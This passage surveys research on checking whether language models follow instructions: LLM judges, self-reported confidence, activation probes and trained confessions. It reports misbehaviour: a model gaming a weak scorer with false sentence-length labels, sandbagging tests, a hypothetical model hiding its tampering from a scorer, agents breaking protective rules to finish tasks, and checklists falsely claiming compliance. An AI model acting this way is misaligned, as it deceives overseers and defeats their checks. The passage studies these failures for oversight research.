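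Agreement between different judges also helps indicate whether a verdict is reliable. On 506 difficult human-labelled cases, Pan and colleagues' four main judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they split, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, so sending a split verdict to a person makes more sense than counting votes.

#### The hardest constraints

The judges in Pan and colleagues' study did worst on five kinds of requirement: staying on topic, keeping to a format, playing a role, meeting a standard of quality and completing the task. All of these except format lack a sharp boundary between success and failure. A program can usually check format exactly, so the judges' poor performance there is a reason to use code for that check.

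Rules with conditions are hard to check even when they are clear. In the customer-service conversations, a silver member has six months to return purchases, a bronze member has 90 days and a guest has 30. A reply that gives a guest 90 days reads as well as the correct one. To catch the mistake, a judge has to find the customer's status in the conversation, pick the matching rule and compare the numbers. When given the relevant rule, the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 76% of the time.

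Ghazarian and colleagues also tried a version of the reconstruction check, in which the judge first inferred which instruction the reply followed, then compared it with the real one. Five of the six judges did worse this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped only to 73%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 73% to 56%. A guard that already has the rule should test the reply against it directly.

Long records of agents' actions are even harder to check. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares judges with human annotators on 200 examples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had used up its resources. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because the answer could depend on the combined effect of many steps spread across long log files.

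### The same verdict for different reasons

People often test a judge by running it twice and seeing whether the verdict changes. For this test, Lee and colleagues repeated the same question five times with randomness switched on. They also rearranged the judge's prompt, for example by listing the constraints in another order, and made harmless changes to the response, such as swapping two independent sentences.

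| What changed | Verdicts that changed, steadiest judge | Verdicts that changed, least steady judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, five runs | 2.9% | 35.4% |
| Layout of the judge's prompt | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| Wording or order of the response | 3.6% | 7.5% |

The first row counts a constraint if any of its five verdicts differed. The other rows compare each new verdict with the original, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first. Verdicts on whether a response was faithful to its source were among the most likely to change when the prompt or response did. Harmless changes corrected mistaken verdicts about as often as they introduced mistakes.

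A judge model can be consistent and still inaccurate. Over five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict on only 2.9% of constraints, the lowest rate of any judge. But it was wrong about 17.8% of them, so it must have repeated most of its mistakes. Turning reasoning on raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 84.8% but also raised the share of constraints on which its verdict changed to 14.1%, so choosing the more consistent version would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

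The reasons behind a steady verdict can also shift. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models write and then judge 320 documents of the kind a human resources department might produce, such as performance reviews. Each judge assessed each document 90 times, with randomness switched off. On average, more than 99% of the verdicts on a given question agreed. Shergadwala then grouped the explanations by the evidence they gave and measured:

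reasoning stability = runs in the largest group of matching reasons / all runs

The stability of the judge's evidence was only 19% for a limit of 200 words. For example, a judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and approve the text both times. Stability was above 90% when the evidence was a particular item in the text, such as a named skill, and ranged from 35% to 83% for matters of style.

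Two judges can quote different sentences to show that a text is encouraging, and both can be right, so a shifting reason isn't always a sign of trouble. But when word counts differ, at most one is correct. Both 185 and 192 are under the limit, so the verdict may have been right, though a similar miscount of a 198-word text could reverse it. Shergadwala didn't measure whether the verdicts were correct. He recommends using code to check everything a program can verify, and the NSVIF results support this. Passing a judge's word count back to the target as advice on how much to cut is also unwise.

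### What a broken constraint says about understanding

An output check tests the text the user will rely on, so it can catch slips and forgotten rules that comprehension questions miss. But if the summary names Northfield Mills, the check doesn't show whether the target misread the ban or just failed to apply it. Trying again may be enough to fix a slip, but a misreading will probably lead to the same error unless the user or the guard rewords the instruction. To find out which happened, the guard can ask about the rule in a copy of the conversation from just before the target started writing. A wrong answer points to a misreading, and a right one makes a slip more likely.

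Passing the check is also weak evidence that the target understood the instruction. A target that misreads the ban as covering only the signatories might still write "the supplier" and "the buyer" by default. That summary would be fine, but later ones might break the ban. This hardly matters for a single document, but if the target will summarise hundreds of contracts, a few comprehension questions could expose the misreading before it does any damage.

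Some instructions can't be checked from the output. If the user tells the target to work only from the contract and not to look up the companies online, even a perfect summary won't show whether it obeyed. A guard could look for forbidden searches in a record of the target's actions, if one exists. Otherwise, it can only ask the target beforehand whether searching is allowed, and the target could answer correctly and still search.

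## Asking the target model to check itself

A guard that sees only the finished summary can't tell whether the target looked up the companies online, but it can ask the target afterwards. Having the target assess its own understanding or output is called *self-verification*. The target has access to the whole conversation and can draw on its own earlier processing, which an outside reader of the text can't see. But it can also repeat its original mistake when it checks its work.

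Self-verification draws on three sources of evidence, and each needs different access to the target:

- *Stated confidence* is the target's estimate that its output follows the instructions. Any model can give a number in words. A finer score needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies, which not every provider reveals.
- A *structured report* lists the instructions and judges whether the output met each one. Any model can write such a report, but training can make it more honest.
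- An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the target's internal states. Whoever uses one needs access to those states and a stock of labelled examples to train it on.

### Turning "yes" into a score

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so even a yes-or-no question can produce a graded score. Chen, de Melo and colleagues use this before the target answers anything. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), they ask the target whether it can answer a question accurately, tell it to reply only yes or no, and calculate:

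P(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the raw scores the model gives to the words "yes" and "no". If they are 2 and 1, P(yes) is 0.73. The target doesn't have to write an answer, so the check needs only one pass through the prompt.

With Phi-3-mini, a model of 3.8 billion parameters, this score separated questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong with an AUROC of 0.65 on trivia, 0.61 on science and 0.53 on school maths problems. Chen and colleagues also combined the scores from several layers and several positions in the prompt, but for this model the combined score ranked trivia and science questions no better than the plain score.

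The same calculation works after the target has answered. The guard shows it the instructions and the response, asks whether the response (A) follows the instructions or (B) doesn't, and calculates:

normalised p(true) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The division matters because a model also gives some probability to replies other than A and B. If it gives A 0.30 and B 0.10, the raw score for A looks like doubt, but the normalised score is 0.75.

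A score taken before the target model answers is the same for every answer it might write, so a guard that checks a particular summary needs a score taken after the summary is written.

### How well confidence predicts broken instructions

Most research on language models' confidence concerns factual answers. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, tested whether the same confidence measures predict when a model fails to follow instructions. They used four models with up to 13 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Phi-3-mini and two sizes of Llama 2. The models answered the IFEval prompts, whose requirements a program can verify, and then scored their own answers.

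The results were close to chance, but Heo and colleagues suspected that the test mixed several things together. A response can follow an instruction and still be poor, and good and bad responses can differ in length. They therefore built three further sets of responses:

- In the easy set, GPT-4 wrote responses that either obeyed an instruction or plainly ignored it. If the instruction asked for at least ten placeholders, a bad response might have two.
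- In the hard set, the bad responses only just failed, for example with eight placeholders. GPT-4 kept good and bad responses to similar lengths in both sets.
- In the realistic set, five models wrote the responses in their usual way, with no control on length.

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models.

| Measure | Own IFEval answers | Easy | Hard | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
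| Stated score from 0 to 9 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Normalised p(true) | 0.47–0.57 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.48–0.61 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Activation probe | – | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

Stated confidence was useful only when the failure was blatant. The probability of the whole response did better on the realistic set, but this advantage disappeared in the sets where good and bad responses had similar lengths. It probably did better because it reflects length. Each extra word lowers the probability of a text, so longer responses look riskier whether or not they break a rule.

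Only the first column is strictly self-verification, because in the other three every model judged the same ready-made responses. The difference shows up in punctuation rules, which the models followed in only 10% to 24% of cases. Heo and colleagues report that stated confidence detected these failures relatively well in the controlled sets, and suggest that the models can recognise the failure but can't suppress a habit learned in training. On the models' own answers, however, stated confidence scored only 0.51 to 0.54 for the same rules, so a model that can detect an error in ready-made text may still miss it in its own.

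The wording of the question may have lowered the scores. The prompt for the 0-to-9 score asked how well the output performed overall, so a model could reasonably give a high mark to a fine letter that broke a rule. Judges do better when they assess one requirement at a time, so a guard that uses stated confidence should probably ask about each requirement separately. The models are also small and old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would do. They do show that a model's stated confidence needs to be tested against real failures before anyone relies on it.

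### Reading the target's internal states

The probe's lead on the easy and realistic sets suggests that a model's internal states can hold information about compliance that its words don't express. As a model reads text, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

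The list of activations is h, the weights are w, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights to give different scores to responses that obey the instructions and responses that don't. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the model's activations lie along it.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, found that a direction in the activations produced by the prompt predicts whether the response will comply. A probe can read it before the model writes its first word. When they pushed the activations along this direction, the model followed more instructions than when they pushed them in random directions, and the quality of its responses didn't suffer. The direction therefore seems to influence the model's behaviour as well as predict it.

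The direction worked on new tasks, but its predictions were near chance on new types of instruction. A probe trained on whether models leave out forbidden words in letters might therefore work for the ban on names in a contract summary, but it would be of little use for the word limit. Since users can write any instruction, a guard built this way would need labelled failures for each type of rule it is meant to cover, and some other check for the rest.

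Heo and colleagues also found that the direction was more closely related to how the prompt was phrased than to how hard the task or the instruction was. This fits the experiments in which models followed a word count under one wording but not another. A low score might therefore be a reason to reword the prompt before generating an answer.

#### Predicting errors before the answer

Newer work on early prediction concerns factual questions. Earlier probes learned from one answer per question, marked right or wrong, but a model choosing at random between two answers will be right on some tries and wrong on others. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong. If three were wrong, the probe should predict 0.3.

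They also let the probe learn which words of the prompt to attend to:

weight of word j = exp(q · h_j) / (exp(q · h_1) + … + exp(q · h_n))

The probe learns q, a list of numbers it uses to give the most informative words more weight. It then takes a weighted sum of the words' activations and converts it into a risk between 0 and 1. This worked better than weighting all the words equally, in one case by 23 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. It also did much better than asking the model beforehand how confident it was.

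Training on the share of wrong answers helped less. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, it raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 for the model that gained most and from 0.85 to 0.86 for the one that gained least. The probes did worse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Llama 2 7B's AUROC there rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

The best check made after the answer still outperformed the best early one, by half a point to 11 points on SQuAD and by up to 14 points on HotpotQA. Miftakhova and Zaytsev attribute this to the length and complexity of the answers, since more of the uncertainty in a long answer arises while the model writes it. A 100-word summary is longer than anything these probes were trained to predict, so an early check on one would probably miss more.

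#### When the probe learns the prompt

A probe can score well and still not measure what its builder thinks it does. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) showed this with probes for *evaluation awareness*, a model's internal sense that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build such a probe by subtracting the average activations on prompts that look like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and paired them in all 36 combinations, keeping the task text identical.

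Two probes built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks pointed in almost the same direction (cosine 0.9995), while probes built from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37. Changing the wording also reversed the correlation between model size and score across four Qwen models. The correlation was +0.94 with one version of the ordinary-use prompt and −0.82 with another, while the wording that announced the test stayed the same.

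Adding more wordings improved the comparison between models, but adding more test items barely helped. Noël also found that a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the two groups of test items differed in style.

These probes come from a simple difference between two averages, while Heo and colleagues trained theirs on labelled outcomes, so the effect may not be the same size for their probes, but the risk still applies. If every failed summary in the training set came from a prompt that said "do not", and every good one from a prompt that said "leave out", a probe could separate the two perfectly by detecting the phrase. Anyone building a probe for a guard should collect failures and successes under many wordings, hold some wordings back for testing, and report how well a meaningless direction does on the same test.

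### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to improve the target's report itself. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model trained to write a second output, a *confession*, about whether its answer followed the instructions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message, which carries more authority than a user's message, asks for a confession.
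3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have satisfied, judges whether it satisfied each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
4. During training, a separate model scores the confession for the completeness of the list, the accuracy of the verdicts and the coverage of the uncertainties.

The score for the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on the task and then admits it keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets another for admitting it. Nobody has to supply the correct verdict for each answer, because the scoring model judges the evidence in the confession.

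OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, then tested it on tasks that were unlike those in training and were designed to provoke behaviour such as breaking instructions, cheating on tests and making up facts. When the model misbehaved, it was very likely to confess.

The method worked best in an experiment where the target model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. OpenAI deliberately had the texts scored by a weak model that was bad at counting. The target learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the scorer often accepted the labels. The same scorer also marked the confessions, but they became more honest during training, and by the end the target confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

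In an example from this test, the user asked for a letter by a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences of alternating lengths. The model reasoned that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. In its confession, it then listed the alternating lengths as a requirement and marked that requirement as broken. A comprehension question about the sentence lengths would have missed this error, because the model could have answered the question correctly.

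*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the weak scorer didn't ruin the confessions too. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. A false denial in the confession might also fool the scorer half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick worked, and if the scorer accepts that account more than half the time, training will favour the honest report.

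Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because the untrained model already denied misbehaviour or didn't mention it. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective, whereas the untrained version often said it was unsure.

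A test of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly, gave the opposite result. The model had read that a score above 50% would stop its release. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model truthfully confessed to giving wrong answers but didn't give the release rule as its reason.

#### What the 4.4% means

OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%. It is easy to read this as the share of violations that the model failed to confess, but it is the share of all cases in which the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess. Cases in which it obeyed are part of the total. To get the share of violations missed, one has to divide by how often the model broke its instructions:

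share of violations missed = share of all cases violated and not confessed / share of all cases violated

The table shows what 4.4% would mean at different violation rates, which are invented.

| Share of cases with a violation | Share of violations missed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 5% | 88% |

The guard in the first section's example reviewed 1,000 outputs and let through 30 of the 100 unreliable ones. It would score 3% on OpenAI's measure, even though it missed 30% of the bad outputs. OpenAI's tests were designed to provoke violations, so the true miss rate of its guard is probably far from the bottom of the table. The 4.4% is also an average over tests with different violation rates. It isn't comparable with the miss rates of other guards, which usually count only bad outputs.

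#### Which violations go unconfessed

Almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. OpenAI presents this as reassuring because it means the model was seldom trying to mislead anyone. But it makes self-reports less useful as a guard against misread instructions, since the model reports violations it knew about more reliably than those caused by misunderstanding.

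Take the target that reads "the parties" as the two people who signed the contract. Its 112-word summary names Northfield Mills, and its confession might look like this:

| Instruction | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | Broken | The summary appears to have about 112 words |
| Do not name the parties | Met | Neither signatory's name appears |
| Give the notice period | Met | The summary gives it as 60 days |

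The target gave the second verdict honestly, but it is wrong. A guard that read only the verdicts would catch the problem with the length but miss the one with the name. The reason in the last column reveals the misreading, so a guard should ask for reasons and compare them with the original instructions. The section on ambiguities might also have exposed the problem if the target had noticed that "the parties" could mean two things, but a model that sees only one reading won't report an ambiguity.

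Confessions can also miss failures that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues point out that a confession has a fixed structure, while a model's written reasoning may mention something unexpected. They tested whether a monitor did better when it could read confessions, either alongside the reasoning or in place of it. The results were mixed, and in many cases confessions were less useful than the reasoning. However, the monitor's task was mostly to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which a report on compliance isn't designed to reveal. Confessions also still work when the model writes no reasoning.

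#### Whether honesty stays easiest

Other AI safety researchers have objected that honesty may be the easiest course only while violations are easy to recognise. If a model can predict what the scorer will notice, it can leave out the rest. Suppose it has subtly tampered with a measurement, and the scorer has a 0.1% chance of noticing unaided. If the model confesses, there is a 5% chance that the scorer will misunderstand the explanation and mark it as inaccurate. With these odds, the model would score higher on average by reporting a few minor faults and leaving out the tampering.

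The confessions paper replies that the scorer can have more computing time than the target and that omissions can be penalised heavily. If an accepted report earns 1 point and a misunderstood one earns nothing, confessing earns 0.95 points on average. Staying silent earns 0.999 points minus 0.1% of the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 49 points before confessing scores higher. The penalty could be much smaller if a stronger scorer noticed more omissions. The paper also predicts that a model trained to report honestly on many tasks will do so by habit, without working out each time what it could get away with.

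Another suggestion is to plant subtle ways to cheat in the training tasks, so that the scorer knows in advance what an honest report should mention. The critics accept that this could help but doubt that a model capable of recognising planted tests would report other violations as honestly. No experiment has settled this. The objection matters little for a contract summary, because a program can count the words whatever the target reports, but it matters much more when an agent has done days of work that no other model can easily check.

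### The target or a separate guard

| Method | What it can draw on | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The conversation | One short reply | Often near chance on subtle failures |
| Confession | The conversation and the target's own processing | A written report, after special training | Repeats the target's misreadings |
| Activation probe | The target's internal states | Very little per output, after collecting labelled examples | Fails on new types of instruction |
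| Separate guard | Whatever text it receives | Reading the instructions, the output and any source material | Can't see the target's internal states |

The reason to ask the target model is that it may have access to information about itself that other models lack. *Looking Inward* (2024) supports this. Models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than other models trained on the same data about them. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Barak and colleagues expect confessions to benefit similarly, because a model writing one can still draw on the internal states that produced its answer. They haven't yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own work than on another model's.

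This access helps much more with questions about what the target did than with questions about what the instructions meant. The target may be the best source on whether it guessed a figure or stopped trying to meet a word count. But it has no special knowledge of what the user meant by "the parties", and it will probably interpret the phrase the same way when checking the summary as when writing it. An LLM judge built on a different model might interpret it differently, though different models can also share errors.

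A self-report is therefore most useful for rules that can be broken without leaving a trace in the output, such as the ban on looking up the companies online. If the target reports that it searched, the user has good reason to discard the summary. A denial is weaker evidence, because the target might not have counted opening a company's website as looking it up.

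## When a model restates its instructions correctly and still breaks them

A guard that asks the target about its instructions assumes that a target that answers correctly will usually produce a sound output. Suppose the target has to keep its summary of the contract under a 100-word limit. It writes a good 90-word summary, but when the user asks for more detail about deliveries, the new version has 130 words. The guard asks for the limit, the target correctly answers 100 words, and the guard lets the summary through. If this happens often, passing the check is only weak evidence that an output is sound.

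### Measuring recall and compliance together

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, measured how often models can repeat their instructions while breaking them. The test, called DriftBench, has 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief gives the aim of a study, five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample, and three to five banned moves. Seven models had to design studies that met all of these, under four conditions:

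- In the single condition, the model writes one proposal.
- In the neutral condition, it writes six versions, and the user says only "Continue" until asking for the final one.
- In the pressure condition, the user keeps asking for improvements, such as a more novel design or one more component.
- In the checkpointed condition, the user applies the same pressure, but the model also reviews the brief after the second and fourth versions.

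The system prompt told the models to refuse any change that would break a hard constraint. Each model worked on each brief twice per condition. A few runs failed, which left 2,116 scored runs.

After each of the first five versions, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to repeat the aim, the constraints and the banned moves word for word. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the final proposals from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the proposal fully respects every hard constraint, a 3 that it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and anything lower that it clearly breaks at least one. The main measure covers the runs under pressure:

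knows-but-violates rate = runs with at least 80% of the brief restated correctly and a score below 4 / all runs

Across the longer conversations, the models restated 97.3% of the items correctly, but their proposals were much worse. Nearly all the items missing from the restatements were lost because a length limit cut off Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies, and Gemini scored 100% with a higher limit.

| Model | Knows-but-violates rate, Opus 4.6 as judge | The same, GPT-5.4 as judge |
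|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The judges put different numbers of proposals below the cut-off because most proposals scored 3 or 4, so a slightly stricter judge moves many of them below it. Between the single and pressure conditions, the average score fell by a similar amount with both judges, from 3.77 to 3.45 with Opus and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4.

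Pressure also doesn't explain all the failures. When GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet and Opus judged the other models, 33% of single proposals scored below 4, compared with 31% in the neutral condition and 53% under pressure.

#### Stretched or broken

The word "violates" is too strong for most of the runs Opus counted towards the rate, because 91.1% of them scored 3, which means no constraint was clearly broken. Opus marked a clear violation in only 4.3% of the runs under pressure, while GPT-5.4 marked one in 26.6%.

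Human raters were stricter than Opus. Four people, including Kruthof, labelled 109 proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. They found a clear violation in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure (37%) and in 2 of 26 single proposals (8%). The raters and a judge model also checked the same 486 constraints one by one. The raters marked 27 as broken, and the judge marked none.

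Some of this gap may exist because the judge saw the compliance checklist at the end of each proposal and the raters didn't. The raters also differed a lot in strictness, with one flagging 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals and another flagging 86 in a different set. Even so, the rate of clear violations, about a third of proposals, is probably a better estimate of serious failures than either end of the 7.9% to 98.7% range.

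The checklists did not help. In the pressure and checkpointed runs of the five commercial models, the judge marked 282 constraints as stretched or broken. The models' own checklists covered 229 of these and reported none as stretched or broken.

#### A wrong number in a measles study

One brief was for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks in US counties, excluding counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set the limit at 1,000 in its first proposal and in every later one. After the fifth version, it correctly restated the limit as 10,000 in the copy of the conversation. In its final checklist, it listed the limit as 1,000 and marked the requirement as met.

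A guard that flagged any wrong number would have caught this error at the second version and stopped the run. After the second and fourth versions, the model gave the wrong number in the copy too, but it got the other eight items right, so it scored 89% and passed the 80% threshold.

That wouldn't have helped with most of the other failures. Kruthof had Opus mark the last restatements of four models again, this time accepting only exact wording. Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Llama still scored between 99.4% and 100%.

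### What a guard learns when every run passes

The chance that an output is bad after it passes a check is:

P(bad | pass) = P(pass | bad) × P(bad) / P(pass)

With Gemini Pro's full replies, every DriftBench run under pressure passed the restatement check. P(pass | bad) and P(pass) are therefore both 1, so P(bad | pass) equals P(bad). For example, Opus found fault with 71 of Llama's 76 proposals under pressure, so the estimated chance of a bad proposal would have been 93.4% both before and after the check. A guard based on the check would have detected none of the bad proposals, with an AUROC of 0.5. Which model wrote a proposal would have been a much better predictor of whether it was bad.

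This result applies only to questions the model can answer by finding the rules in the conversation and copying them. The brief stayed in the conversation throughout, and even the longest run filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, so the restatement check didn't test whether the model remembered the rules. It also didn't test whether the model could apply them to a case.

A model can also follow rules that it fails to state when asked. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints? (2026)* describes a model trained to leave certain ingredients out of recipes. Training raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing the constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A check based on the model's answers would have flagged many recipes that followed the constraints. These constraints came from training instead of the prompt, so the model had no text to copy.

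### Defining a concept without being able to use it

An instruction often names a concept, such as a haiku, without explaining it. A model may define the concept correctly and still apply it wrongly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

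Their definition starts from how exams work. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual human mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone, S. A model has potemkin understanding if:

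f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

In other words, the model passes a test that would prove understanding in a person, but still gets other cases wrong.

To measure this, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers also asked it to use the concept in three ways:

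| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because the researchers doubled the error rate there. Guessing would get half of those answers right, so doubling the error rate makes guessing score 1. Classification had the fewest wrong answers, although the 0.55 quoted alone makes it look like the hardest task.

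The models also contradicted themselves. Each wrote an example meant either to fit a concept or not to fit it, then judged in a new conversation whether it fit. GPT-4o's answers conflicted in 32% of cases, and o3-mini's in about 2%. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept would have agreed with itself, so for GPT-4o at least, a fixed misreading doesn't explain all the errors.

#### Objections to the potemkin result

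A definition may be too easy a test, since students can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required correct answers to some classification questions, then checked whether the model got ten more right. The extra questions improved the results only modestly. However, the standard is demanding, because a model with 90% accuracy on each question would get all ten right only 35% of the time if its errors were independent.

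Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers replied with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but people's scores on the same questions would have been stronger evidence. The definition also counts any wrong answer as a sign of misunderstanding, so it doesn't distinguish a model that understands rhyme but slips and writes one bad line from a model that misunderstands rhyme.

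The models date from early 2025 or before, and the gap seems to be closing in the strongest models. *HEARSAYBENCH (2026)* uses 400 scenarios about human rights to compare how well 15 models understand a person's situation with how well they reason about what it permits. All 15 scored lower on the reasoning, by 24% on average but by only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol.

### Requirements lost in a larger task

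People often forget to do something they had planned because another task takes their attention. Psychologists call the ability to remember such plans *prospective memory*. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, looked for a similar effect in language models. Mittal took prompts from IFEval, whose requirements a program can verify, and added other work to each one, such as maths problems or an article to summarise. The table shows how often three models met the formatting requirement.

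| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Five maths problems, with a reminder | 92.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

Compliance fell most for requirements that apply at the end of a response. Adding one maths problem reduced DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 percentage points, while all three models continued to follow bans on particular words. Each type had only six test prompts, so the individual figures are rough. Prohibitions were also among the more reliably followed types in DriftBench, where the judges found that models stretched or broke 3.6% of them under pressure, compared with 25.7% of limits on resources such as budgets.

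The reminder may not account for all of the large improvement, because the prompts with and without it also differed in other ways. The prompt with the reminder put the requirement under a heading that marked it as important, and it left out the original writing task. Without the reminder, a model might have to write an essay as well as solve the maths problems, so some of the improvement could come from having less to do.

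Mittal ran a smaller but cleaner comparison, giving the models one to five requirements at once and changing only whether the prompt ended with the reminder. The reminder raised the share of responses that met every requirement by just 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points on average. In individual settings, the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, though each setting had only ten prompts.

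The checkpoints in DriftBench, also a kind of reminder, had mixed results too. They cut the knows-but-violates rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama, and made no difference for Gemini Pro. Human raters found clear violations in 36% of the proposals written with checkpoints, almost the same share as without them.

Kruthof also had GPT-5.4-mini read each version and warn the model which constraints it was breaking. This reduced the rate for Gemini Flash-Lite from 76.3% to 50.0% but had no detectable effect on the other three models in that test. Naming the broken rule may therefore not fix the output, so a guard needs to check the new version too.

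### Why models break rules they can state

Forgetting probably doesn't explain the DriftBench results, since the models could repeat the brief whenever they were prompted to. Three other explanations are more plausible, and each suggests a different remedy: another instruction competes with the rule, the task leaves the model too little capacity to follow it, or the model follows the user's latest message instead.

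#### Competing instructions

The clearest evidence for competition comes from tests of agents. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) designed office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a required signature. The rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task referred to, and everything else stayed the same. A program checked whether the agent had changed anything the rule protected, so the results don't depend on a judge's strictness. The table gives average violation rates for 12 open models.

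| Where the rule appeared | Ordinary run | Run with instructions to keep going until done |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents rarely missed the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure to finish, the agent had been shown the rule before it first used a work tool. A judge model read 98 of these runs and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting. The most common reason the judge found for breaking rules under pressure was, by far, the user's goal. The agents seem to have treated the document as less important than the user's request, which asking them what the rule says would not have revealed.

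In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) describes how available tools, as well as competing instructions, can draw a model away from an instruction. In all ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open files one by one, then processed them in a batch. Removing the batch tools raised compliance from 0% to about 75%, but this doesn't show that the models gave the instruction more weight, because it also removed the easiest way to disobey.

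#### Too much to do

Mittal's extra tasks didn't conflict with the formatting requirements, so workload alone seems able to cause failures. In DriftBench, the pressure both added work and encouraged violations, because nearly every request called for a more elaborate study. But elaboration didn't make violations unavoidable, since GPT-5.4's proposals also grew more complex under pressure while its average adherence hardly changed.

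A model can also understand a rule and attend to it but still lack a reliable way to carry it out. Vasileva describes a task in which the word counts of a series of sentences had to read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised its sentences but miscounted in two of three pairs. Llama 405B showed less understanding but guaranteed itself a perfect score by copying its first three sentences in reverse order.

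#### Yielding to the latest message

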